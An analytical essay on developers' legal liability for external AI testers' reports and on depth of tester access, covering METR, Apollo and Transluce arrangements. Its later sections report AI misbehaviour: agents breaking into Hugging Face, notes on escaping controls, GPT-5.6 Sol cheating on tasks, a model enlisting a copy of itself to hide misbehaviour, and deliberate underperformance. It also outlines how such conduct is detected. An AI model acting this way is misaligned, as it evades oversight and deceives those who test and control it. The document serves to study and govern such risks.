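A developer that blocks publication of a tester's report, or cuts half of it, may still have to give the full report to someone who sues. How much the report harms the developer depends mostly on what the developer did after reading it.

### One warning, followed into court

Suppose an external tester tests a health assistant before release and finds that in 3 of 100 conversations it tells people who have missed a dose of a heart drug to take a double dose. The tester reports this in writing. The developer could fix the fault for $4 million, including the cost of a short delay, but launches on schedule. Three months later a user follows the advice, ends up in intensive care and sues.

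Her main claim would be negligence, which requires her to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused her a loss as a result. The report helps her show that the developer fell short, because the law generally holds people responsible for harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen, and a developer that had read about doubled doses can't easily argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The report also helps with causation because it described the flaw that led to her injury, whereas a report on the model's hacking skills would have helped her little.

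Foreseeing a danger doesn't settle whether the developer should have removed it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

Negligent if: cost of precaution < chance of harm × size of harm

Suppose 10,000 users of the heart drug ask about missed doses. At the tester's rate of 3 in 100, 300 of them get the bad advice, and if one in 20 of those suffers an injury worth $1 million, the expected harm is $15 million. Launching without a $4 million repair then looks negligent. If the tester had found the fault in only 1 of 1,000 conversations, the expected harm would have been $0.5 million, and the developer could have argued that launching without the repair was reasonable. Juries seldom do this calculation,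 but lawyers argue over its parts, and the tester's report provides a failure rate that the injured user could hardly have worked out herself.

Compensation would cover an injured user's medical bills, lost earnings and suffering. She could also seek punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of fraud, oppression or malice. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety, and an ignored warning is close to ideal evidence of that. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy burned in a Ford Pinto, after evidence that Ford's own crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel system. The jury had awarded $125 million. The US Supreme Court has since discouraged punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation, so a user awarded $1 million in compensation might get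 up to about $9 million more in punitive damages.

Her lawyers would probably also claim that the assistant was a defective product. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

### How the other side gets the report

In discovery, a stage before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The injured user's lawyers could ask for the report, the developer's emails about it and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. They could also subpoena the tester. A confidentiality contract would not excuse the tester from complying, and OpenAI's published terms let testers make disclosures that a court requires. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets, so a report may determine the outcome of a case without becoming public.

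The tester's report is a statement made outside court, and the rule against hearsay often excludes such statements when a party offers them to prove that their contents are true. But the user can still offer the report to show that the developer had received a warning, whether or not the warning was accurate. To prove that the model was faulty, she could call the tester as a witness or hire an expert.

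Litigants have a harder time getting evidence from government institutes. Federal agencies have their own procedures for refusing to testify in private lawsuits, and classified results could be entirely unavailable. It would be easier to get an unclassified CAISI report by asking the developer for its copy.

Deleting documented findings is a bad idea because a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence. If a court finds that the company destroyed some on purpose, it may tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve eleven categories of material in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These included everything about the attack, earlier unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models,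 and any complaint or recommendation about extra safeguards for testing. An external tester's emails to OpenAI on those subjects would presumably be covered.

### Claims that need no injured person

A state can act against misleading advertising before anyone gets hurt. Under the Florida statute that the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) has invoked against OpenAI, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. If the maker of the health assistant advertised it as thoroughly tested and safe while holding the tester's report, and a court counted each of 2,000 Florida subscribers as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $20 million. Staying uninformed might not protect the company much, because a violation is wilful under the statute if the company "knew or should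 have known" that its conduct was deceptive.

Investors have a narrower claim. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not support a private suit under the main rule against securities fraud. Investors must identify a false statement or a half-truth. So a developer needn't announce every bad finding, but it takes a risk if it tells investors that outside experts found nothing serious when a private report contradicts this. The risk grows when a company sells shares to the public, because investors who sue over a misleading registration statement generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed for a stock-market listing by June 2026, days before New York's attorney general subpoenaed it on behalf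 of a coalition of 42 states.

A developer that learns of a problem may also have to report it quickly. California's SB 53, most of which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of an incident that poses imminent danger. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and prohibited deceptive statements count as violations, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation* (2026). A developer might first learn of a reportable incident from a tester. However, the law's definition of an incident excludes deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke, so a finding like Apollo Research's about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 probably wouldn't qualify.

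### What plaintiffs and investigators have used so far

Nobody appears to have used an external tester's pre-deployment report against a developer in a US court yet. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, filed on 1 June 2026, comes closest.

Florida supports its claim that ChatGPT is dangerous with tests by people OpenAI never invited to test it. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and got ChatGPT to give them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that in 90% of cases, chatbots including ChatGPT supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. Both tested publicly available products, so OpenAI could not have avoided this evidence by denying external testers access before release.

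In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily published a technical report acknowledging that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. Three years later, Florida is quoting that report to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. A system card that summarises a tester's findings could be used in the same way.

But Florida faults OpenAI for testing too little. It alleges that the company evaluated GPT-4o for one week instead of months to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It claims that OpenAI was negligent in testing inadequately and deceptive in telling the public that its testing was adequate. Private plaintiffs make similar accusations. Allan Brooks's amended complaint (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) describes his delusions and financial losses as the foreseeable result of a decision to curtail safety testing. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice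 Law Project, 2026) also alleges that testing was compressed into one week. These are allegations that OpenAI can contest.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. They allege that the company misled users about whether its safety testing was adequate and that the risks were foreseeable, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and that OpenAI has pointed to its protections for younger users. Press accounts of the suits mention no report by an external tester.

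The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, opened a wider inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that two weeks after confirming the inquiry, the FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and that it plans to send others to third-party organisations.

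Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands also cover some marketing materials. An agency that has both a company's advertising and its internal safety documents can look for contradictions between them, and a tester's private report would be an obvious place to look. The FTC hasn't said publicly whether it wants such reports, or whether testers are among the third parties it has in mind.

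The Hugging Face attack created a different kind of exposure because the test itself caused the harm. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it did so responsibly. They wrote that the company had been "on notice", citing press reports that an agent had left notes on escaping internal controls and that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. Alabama followed with a subpoena under its deceptive-practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI ran that evaluation itself, but an external tester using a version without safeguards could cause a similar accident, and the victim would probably sue both the developer and the tester.

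### Why ignorance is a poor defence

A cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to refuse external testers, since the developer can't be accused of ignoring a warning it never received. American courts have considered this argument many times in other industries. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers had a duty to test their products and would be judged by what an expert would know. Under that standard, the maker of the health assistant could be negligent for failing to discover the doubled doses.

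Competitors' failure to test is also not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court still found the owners negligent. If AI developers normally give external testers access, a company that refuses will find its decision even harder to defend.

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that cancelled a test because it expected a bad result might meet these conditions, but one that had never thought of the test would not. Directors also have their own reason to want information. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let shareholders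 sue the directors of an ice-cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had allegedly set up no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's main companies are also Delaware corporations.

Testing can also help a developer defend itself. If the maker of the health assistant had fixed the fault and tested again, and one rare error had still got through, the same file would show that the company looked for problems and fixed them. Prosecutors may come to give credit for this too. In the autumn of 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force on "super intelligence", whose jobs include writing guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. The National Law Review (2026) advises AI companies to improve how they document and escalate incidents.

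Still, a developer can benefit legally from not testing. If nobody tested the health assistant, the injured user has to pay experts to show that a reasonable test would have found the flaw, and she has little chance of punitive damages. She may never learn that other users got the same advice.

### Privilege and its limits

Developers could try to keep a tester's report out of discovery by putting a lawyer in charge of the test. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If a test found that an AI assistant recommended double doses, employees would still have to answer questions about whether they knew.

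Routine test reports are hard to withhold from plaintiffs under these rules. After hackers stole data on Capital One's customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing, partly because Mandiant was already under contract for similar work and would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. A developer that invites testers before every launch would have the same difficulty.

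Sharing the report can also end its privilege. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government can't then withhold them from private litigants. A developer would therefore have to choose between keeping test results privileged and showing them to CAISI. Publishing them in a system card raises the same problem.

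A few courts have recognised a self-critical-analysis privilege for organisations that honestly examine their own failings, but it has not spread widely. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), when a federal court protected a hospital's reviews of patient care. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews held before an accident, because companies already have enough other reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits. External testing before release looks more like those safety reviews than like a hospital's peer review.

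Legislatures have given companies that audit themselves more protection than judges have. Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 states passed laws protecting companies that audited their own compliance with environmental rules. Some laws kept the audits out of court, and others reduced or waived penalties for violations that companies reported and corrected. Supporters argued that without these protections, companies would be afraid to look for violations.

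A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the laws had made factories audit more. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that violations disclosed under a federal policy that cut penalties for self-reporting were typically minor compared with those that inspectors caught. Factories had to obey environmental law whether they audited or not, which gave them a reason to audit anyway. AI developers are freer to stop inviting testers, so a privilege might change their behaviour more than factories'.

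A better reason to hesitate over a legal privilege for testers' reports is that it would mainly protect developers that did nothing about the flaws reported to them, which is the conduct that testing is supposed to prevent. A developer that repaired a reported flaw will usually want the jury to see the report.

### SB 813 and safe harbours

California came close to offering developers a different protection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of Senate Bill 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and certification would have given developers an affirmative defence against certain civil claims. The maker of the health assistant might have used its certificate to defeat the injured user's lawsuit.

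The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such defence. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the law identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

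That clause is weaker than it may look because it concerns the fact that an audit took place, and nothing in the text keeps the audit's findings from the other side. If a developer told the jury about its audit, the injured user could read out the warning it produced. The law also defines the audits it covers as checks on the internal controls needed to comply with state law, which may not include an open-ended search like METR's for dangerous abilities. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, but the agency has until the start of 2028 to set its criteria, and auditors can't follow a standard until one has been identified.

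"Safe harbour" can also mean legal protection for the testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators to make AI companies more transparent. These would protect researchers from hacking charges and from developers' lawsuits over broken terms of use, but they would not reduce a developer's liability to an injured user. SB 813 as signed contains neither kind of safe harbour. Invited testers have permission to probe the model, so they need legal protection less than uninvited researchers like those whose results Florida is citing.

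### Who carries the exposure

The health assistant example shows how the cost is distributed. Suppose the flaw injures 15 people if the developer leaves it in and one if the developer repairs it. Suppose also that compensation is $1 million per injury and that punitive damages, when a court awards them, are three times the compensation. The example uses invented chances of losing in court and leaves out the cost of the test itself.

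| What the developer does | Expected compensation | Expected punitive damages | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 15 injuries × 40% = $6m | $0 | $0 | $6m |
| Tests and repairs | 1 injury × 20% = $0.2m | $0 | $4m | $4.2m |
| Tests and ignores the result | 15 injuries × 80% = $12m | 30% × $45m = $13.5m | $0 | $25.5m |

With these figures, ignoring the report is by far the most expensive choice, and testing and repairing is the cheapest. Even a developer that cares only about money would test and repair, so the less committed Developer B from the earlier example would behave just like Developer A. Users would be safer, but outsiders would learn nothing about either company's commitment from their behavior.

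If victims find it hard to trace their injuries to the model, and the chance of losing in court falls below 28%, never testing becomes cheaper than testing and repairing. At 10%, never testing costs $1.5 million, which is $2.7 million less than testing and repairing. B would then do better to keep testers out, while A might accept the extra cost, so granting access would help distinguish A from B. Legal exposure is therefore most useful as a signal of commitment where courts are least able to identify faults that developers didn't test for.

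Even careful developers face some legal exposure. A thorough tester may report 40 faults, and a developer that repairs the worst 30 and leaves ten minor ones has made a reasonable decision. If one of those ten then contributes to an injury, a jury that knows about the injury may find it hard to believe that the fault ever looked minor. Developers that invite more testers collect more of these warnings. A developer can partly protect itself by recording why it left each fault unrepaired, as OpenAI did when it rejected some recommendations on gpt-oss, but recording a bad reason would increase its exposure.

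On the evidence so far, developers that test and act on the results face little legal risk. The lawsuits against OpenAI allege hurried testing and false assurances, and none is known to penalize a company for giving external testers access. That could change once a plaintiff obtains a tester's private report. A developer that expects to ignore findings has reason to ask for them by phone, since a conversation is harder to prove than a document. Testers could expose this practice by stating in their published reports whether they delivered their findings in writing before launch.

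## How deep the access goes

A developer can say that outsiders tested its model whether they used a chat window for an afternoon or worked in its offices for four months. Deeper access lets testers find out more, but it also takes more of the developer's time and increases the risk of exposed secrets, reputational damage and lawsuits.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that testers miss too much if they have only black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets testers examine and alter the model's inner workings. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and checked the model, such as code, training data and internal test results. The paper also argues that testers should always state what access they had, because readers can't interpret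 the results otherwise. One co-author, Marius Hobbhahn, heads Apollo Research and so had a professional interest in the paper's conclusion, but other researchers can check its technical claims.

### From a chat window to a desk

Developers can open up in smaller steps than these three categories suggest. The table lists eight, from shallowest to deepest.

| Access | What the tester can newly establish | Cost it raises most |
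|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | What customers could get the model to do | Time, to prepare access before launch |
| Safeguards-off version | Whether a refusal hides an ability | Unflattering findings |
| Visible reasoning text | How the model reached its answer | Leaks, since rivals could train on the text |
| Fine-tuning | Whether an ability is missing or only dormant | Time, since training and retesting take days |
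| Model internals | What the model registers but never writes down | Leaks, above all of the weights |
| Training records and incident files | What caused a behaviour, and whether it has already done harm | Legal exposure |
| Staff interviews | What the files leave out | Unflattering findings and staff time |
| Embedded work | Whether daily practice matches official policy | Leaks, for as long as the work lasts |

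Suppose a tester asks an unreleased model to break into a practice network, and the model refuses. The tester now knows that a customer who asked in the same way would get no help. A cleverer request might still work, so a tester who can only query the model can prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out.

When a model refuses to hack into a test network, testers can use a version without safeguards to check whether it is able to. If that version breaks in, the model has the skill, and a jailbreak might let users get at it. If it fails, it may lack the skill or may be underperforming on purpose. Access to the raw reasoning sometimes shows which, for instance if it includes a remark that the network looks artificial and that a low score would be prudent.

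But a model can hold back without writing anything of the kind. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, is a stronger check. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without the password. A few good demonstrations often fully restored the hidden ability. If the model in the example still can't break in after such training, it probably lacks the skill. METR's predecessor could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and warned that it could not reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities without fine-tuning the final version.

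Access to the model's internals makes it much faster to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. A tester might want to add 20 tokens of apparent nonsense to a forbidden request so that the model complies. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one of the 20, and someone with only a chat window would have to try them one at a time. A tester with the weights can estimate the effect of every change in one calculation, then try the most promising few hundred. Testers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. Developers fear that someone will steal the weights, but Casper and colleagues answered that testers could run these calculations remotely or at a secure site.

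None of this explains why a model holds back. Training records might show that an early scoring rule rewarded it for looking harmless, and incident files might show that it has already deceived the developer's staff. Those files create the most legal exposure because they record what the developer knew and when.

Internal material also lets testers check the developer's reasoning. In its May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answers. It also pointed to its earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys, and thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

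Employees can tell a tester which files to ask for and describe worrying experiments that nobody wrote up. Embedded evaluators also have time to follow a lead from one file to the next over several weeks, and to see whether staff obey safety rules when a deadline is close.

There is little experimental evidence on how much the depth of access matters. The most direct evidence comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever the software grading its answers tended to overrate, then challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The experiment tested only one model, and only one team had query-only access. Because the successful teams had both weights and data,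 it also can't show which helped more.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much more than query access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but its estimates of the model's time horizon still ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

METR gave the model coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were more than 100. The range in METR's results came from how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

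As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 40%, which suggests a time horizon below eight hours because it is under half. Leaving them out gives four successes in six attempts, or 67%, and counting them as successes gives 80%, so both of these rules suggest a horizon above eight hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate of 71 hours had a very wide error range.

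Deeper access would not have shown METR which rule to use, because the rules suit different questions. A company that wants the model to do a day's programming without cheating needs the strict count, while someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means might prefer a looser one. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, and with more time it could have varied the wording and measured the difference.

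METR's most important conclusion about the model's abilities was that it could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured because OpenAI had caught and reported this. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought a traditional test before release could not settle whether a model had done so, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

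OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for secrets, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR still told readers not to treat the test as formal oversight they could rely on.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR broader access for its Frontier Risk Report. Each let METR test its most capable internal model, with raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the public report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing that it had. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not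 to invite comparisons between the companies.

Letting a company withdraw without public notice is a big concession, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. It may also have drawn in more companies, since METR's other listed partnerships on particular models had involved only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The September pledges and the terms that followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed bringing external evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, using the phrase "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

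Employees don't all see the same things, so this could mean broad or narrow access. A company's lawyers, for example, may never see its training code. Anthropic made its version more specific on 15 October by comparing METR's access with that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November. The table compares these arrangements with METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Limits and exclusions | Publication and redaction |
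|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June | Abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Remote access to the model, plus written answers and incident reports | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text |
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | Narrow questions; for SecureBio, the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Not stated | Least information of the three tiers | Anthropic must approve |
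| Anthropic, second tier | Broader than the first | Not stated | More information than the first tier, less than the third | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six staff | Not stated | No customer data, legally privileged material or architecture | No veto; "narrowly defined" redactions that METR can publicly question |
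| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' safeguards; six staff | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees only | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not stated | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as it goes |
| OpenAI and METR, planned | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then a test of monitoring | Not stated | One run in the first phase | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
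| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

### METR's desks at Anthropic

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. This may matter more than the laptops and office space, since employees can mention documents that testers wouldn't otherwise know to ask for. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

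Accounts differ on the three exclusions. Reuters described customer data, legally privileged material and architecture as off limits to METR, whereas UA.News and an earlier report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, presented them as material Anthropic could remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because an evaluator who could see an incident file but not quote it could still say whether the incident was serious. The stricter reading seems correct for architecture, given Anthropic's fear of leaks.

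UA.News also reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison holds for the daily contact with staff, but a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't ask them to leave.

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined from inside the company how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could check the findings only in part. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

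For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions it had announced three weeks earlier. Either the new terms didn't cover this work or the definition was less narrow than it sounded. Much of the missing evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Outside experts could have been most useful in interpreting this evidence, but they couldn't see it.

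In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so readers who get only a verdict have to trust the evaluator's judgment. If the evidence were published, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions and spot evaluators who go easy on companies, and rival developers could copy safety methods that work.

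She accepts that trade secrets will prevent full disclosure, and Anthropic's case complicates her argument. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up too fast, publishing what made it faster could add to the danger. This is a stronger reason to keep methods secret than to withhold measurements, though readers can sometimes infer a method from a detailed measurement.

### OpenAI's four pilots

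OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes evaluators working in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Few outsiders had seen such material before, but each evaluator gets only some of it.

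Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To answer the first question, Apollo will see training results with the available reasoning and the rewards the model received, and it can query checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but that it cannot withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable.

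The rules on conversations are tighter. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI decides which ones to approve. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Someone with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to accept that condition. Apollo also can't publish anything it learned in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quotes.

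Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. The nonprofit will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. Its staff can run some of their own tests and study raw reasoning, many transcripts of past runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and must approve each member of the team.

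Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish its results on that model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still see them, because it receives the unredacted findings. Transluce can also appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

The METR and Goodfire pilots are harder to assess. OpenAI said it "intend[s]" to do the METR work, in which METR would set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors had missed. Goodfire will examine models' internals, mostly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. To thezvi, this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that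 Goodfire turned it down. If that is true, Goodfire has shown some independence, though it is still unusual for an evaluator to work for a client that tried to buy it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the pilots are too narrow. As she read the terms, only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack messages. She compared this to being an employee who may discuss company business only with approved colleagues.

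Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knows what evaluators ask for. Transluce, which has strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

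OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they had heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

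The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't kept its promise, because evaluators who have to work from approved lists of models, claims and colleagues don't have what most people would understand by employee-like access. But OpenAI is offering much more than it gave METR in June, and thezvi, who also thinks the company has fallen short, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them. Some of the pressure did come from outside, since OpenAI presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

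Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to meeting its own pledge, and did so sooner, but only for METR. SecureBio still needs permission to publish, and Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage. OpenAI has brought in more organisations on narrower terms, so each company is open in some respects and closed in others.

### Can one score measure depth?

Developers are hard to rank on a single scale of access because the steps don't always come in order. METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anyone can download those models, so a tester can fine-tune them and examine their internals without asking, but can't interview DeepSeek's staff or read its incident files. METR's access at Anthropic isn't simply deeper or shallower than this, since it includes staff and internal systems but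 not the architecture.

Different claims need different evidence. Queries may be enough to show that a beginner can't get help with a weapon from the public product. To show that the model itself lacks the knowledge, a tester needs a version without safeguards and probably fine-tuning. Checking a claim that training never rewarded deception requires training records, and checking a claim that the company has disclosed every serious incident requires its files and people willing to talk about them. A developer could therefore score eight out of ten on a general scale of access and still withhold the evidence needed to check its main safety claim.

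A score would also have to account for who selects the material. Suppose a developer has 200 incident files, ten of them serious. A tester who picks 40 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one serious file. If the developer picks the 40, the chance could be zero, even though the announced number of files would be the same.

The tester's skill matters too. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Her company is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports her point, since METR's difficulty was deciding how to score what it saw.

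A standard description of access would be more useful than a score. Transluce plans to record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare developers on what matters to them, such as whether testers could speak to staff privately.

### Commitment or trust in a chosen tester

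Deep access can cost a less committed developer more than a committed one, because the less committed developer has more to hide. In the earlier example, a test had a 10% chance of a damaging finding for Developer A and a 40% chance for the less committed Developer B. Suppose access to incident files and staff interviews raises the chance to 15% for A and 90% for B. At $50 million a finding, A's expected cost rises from $5 million to $7.5 million and B's from $20 million to $45 million. The gap grows from $15 million to $37.5 million, so deep access would be a better sign of commitment than shallow access.

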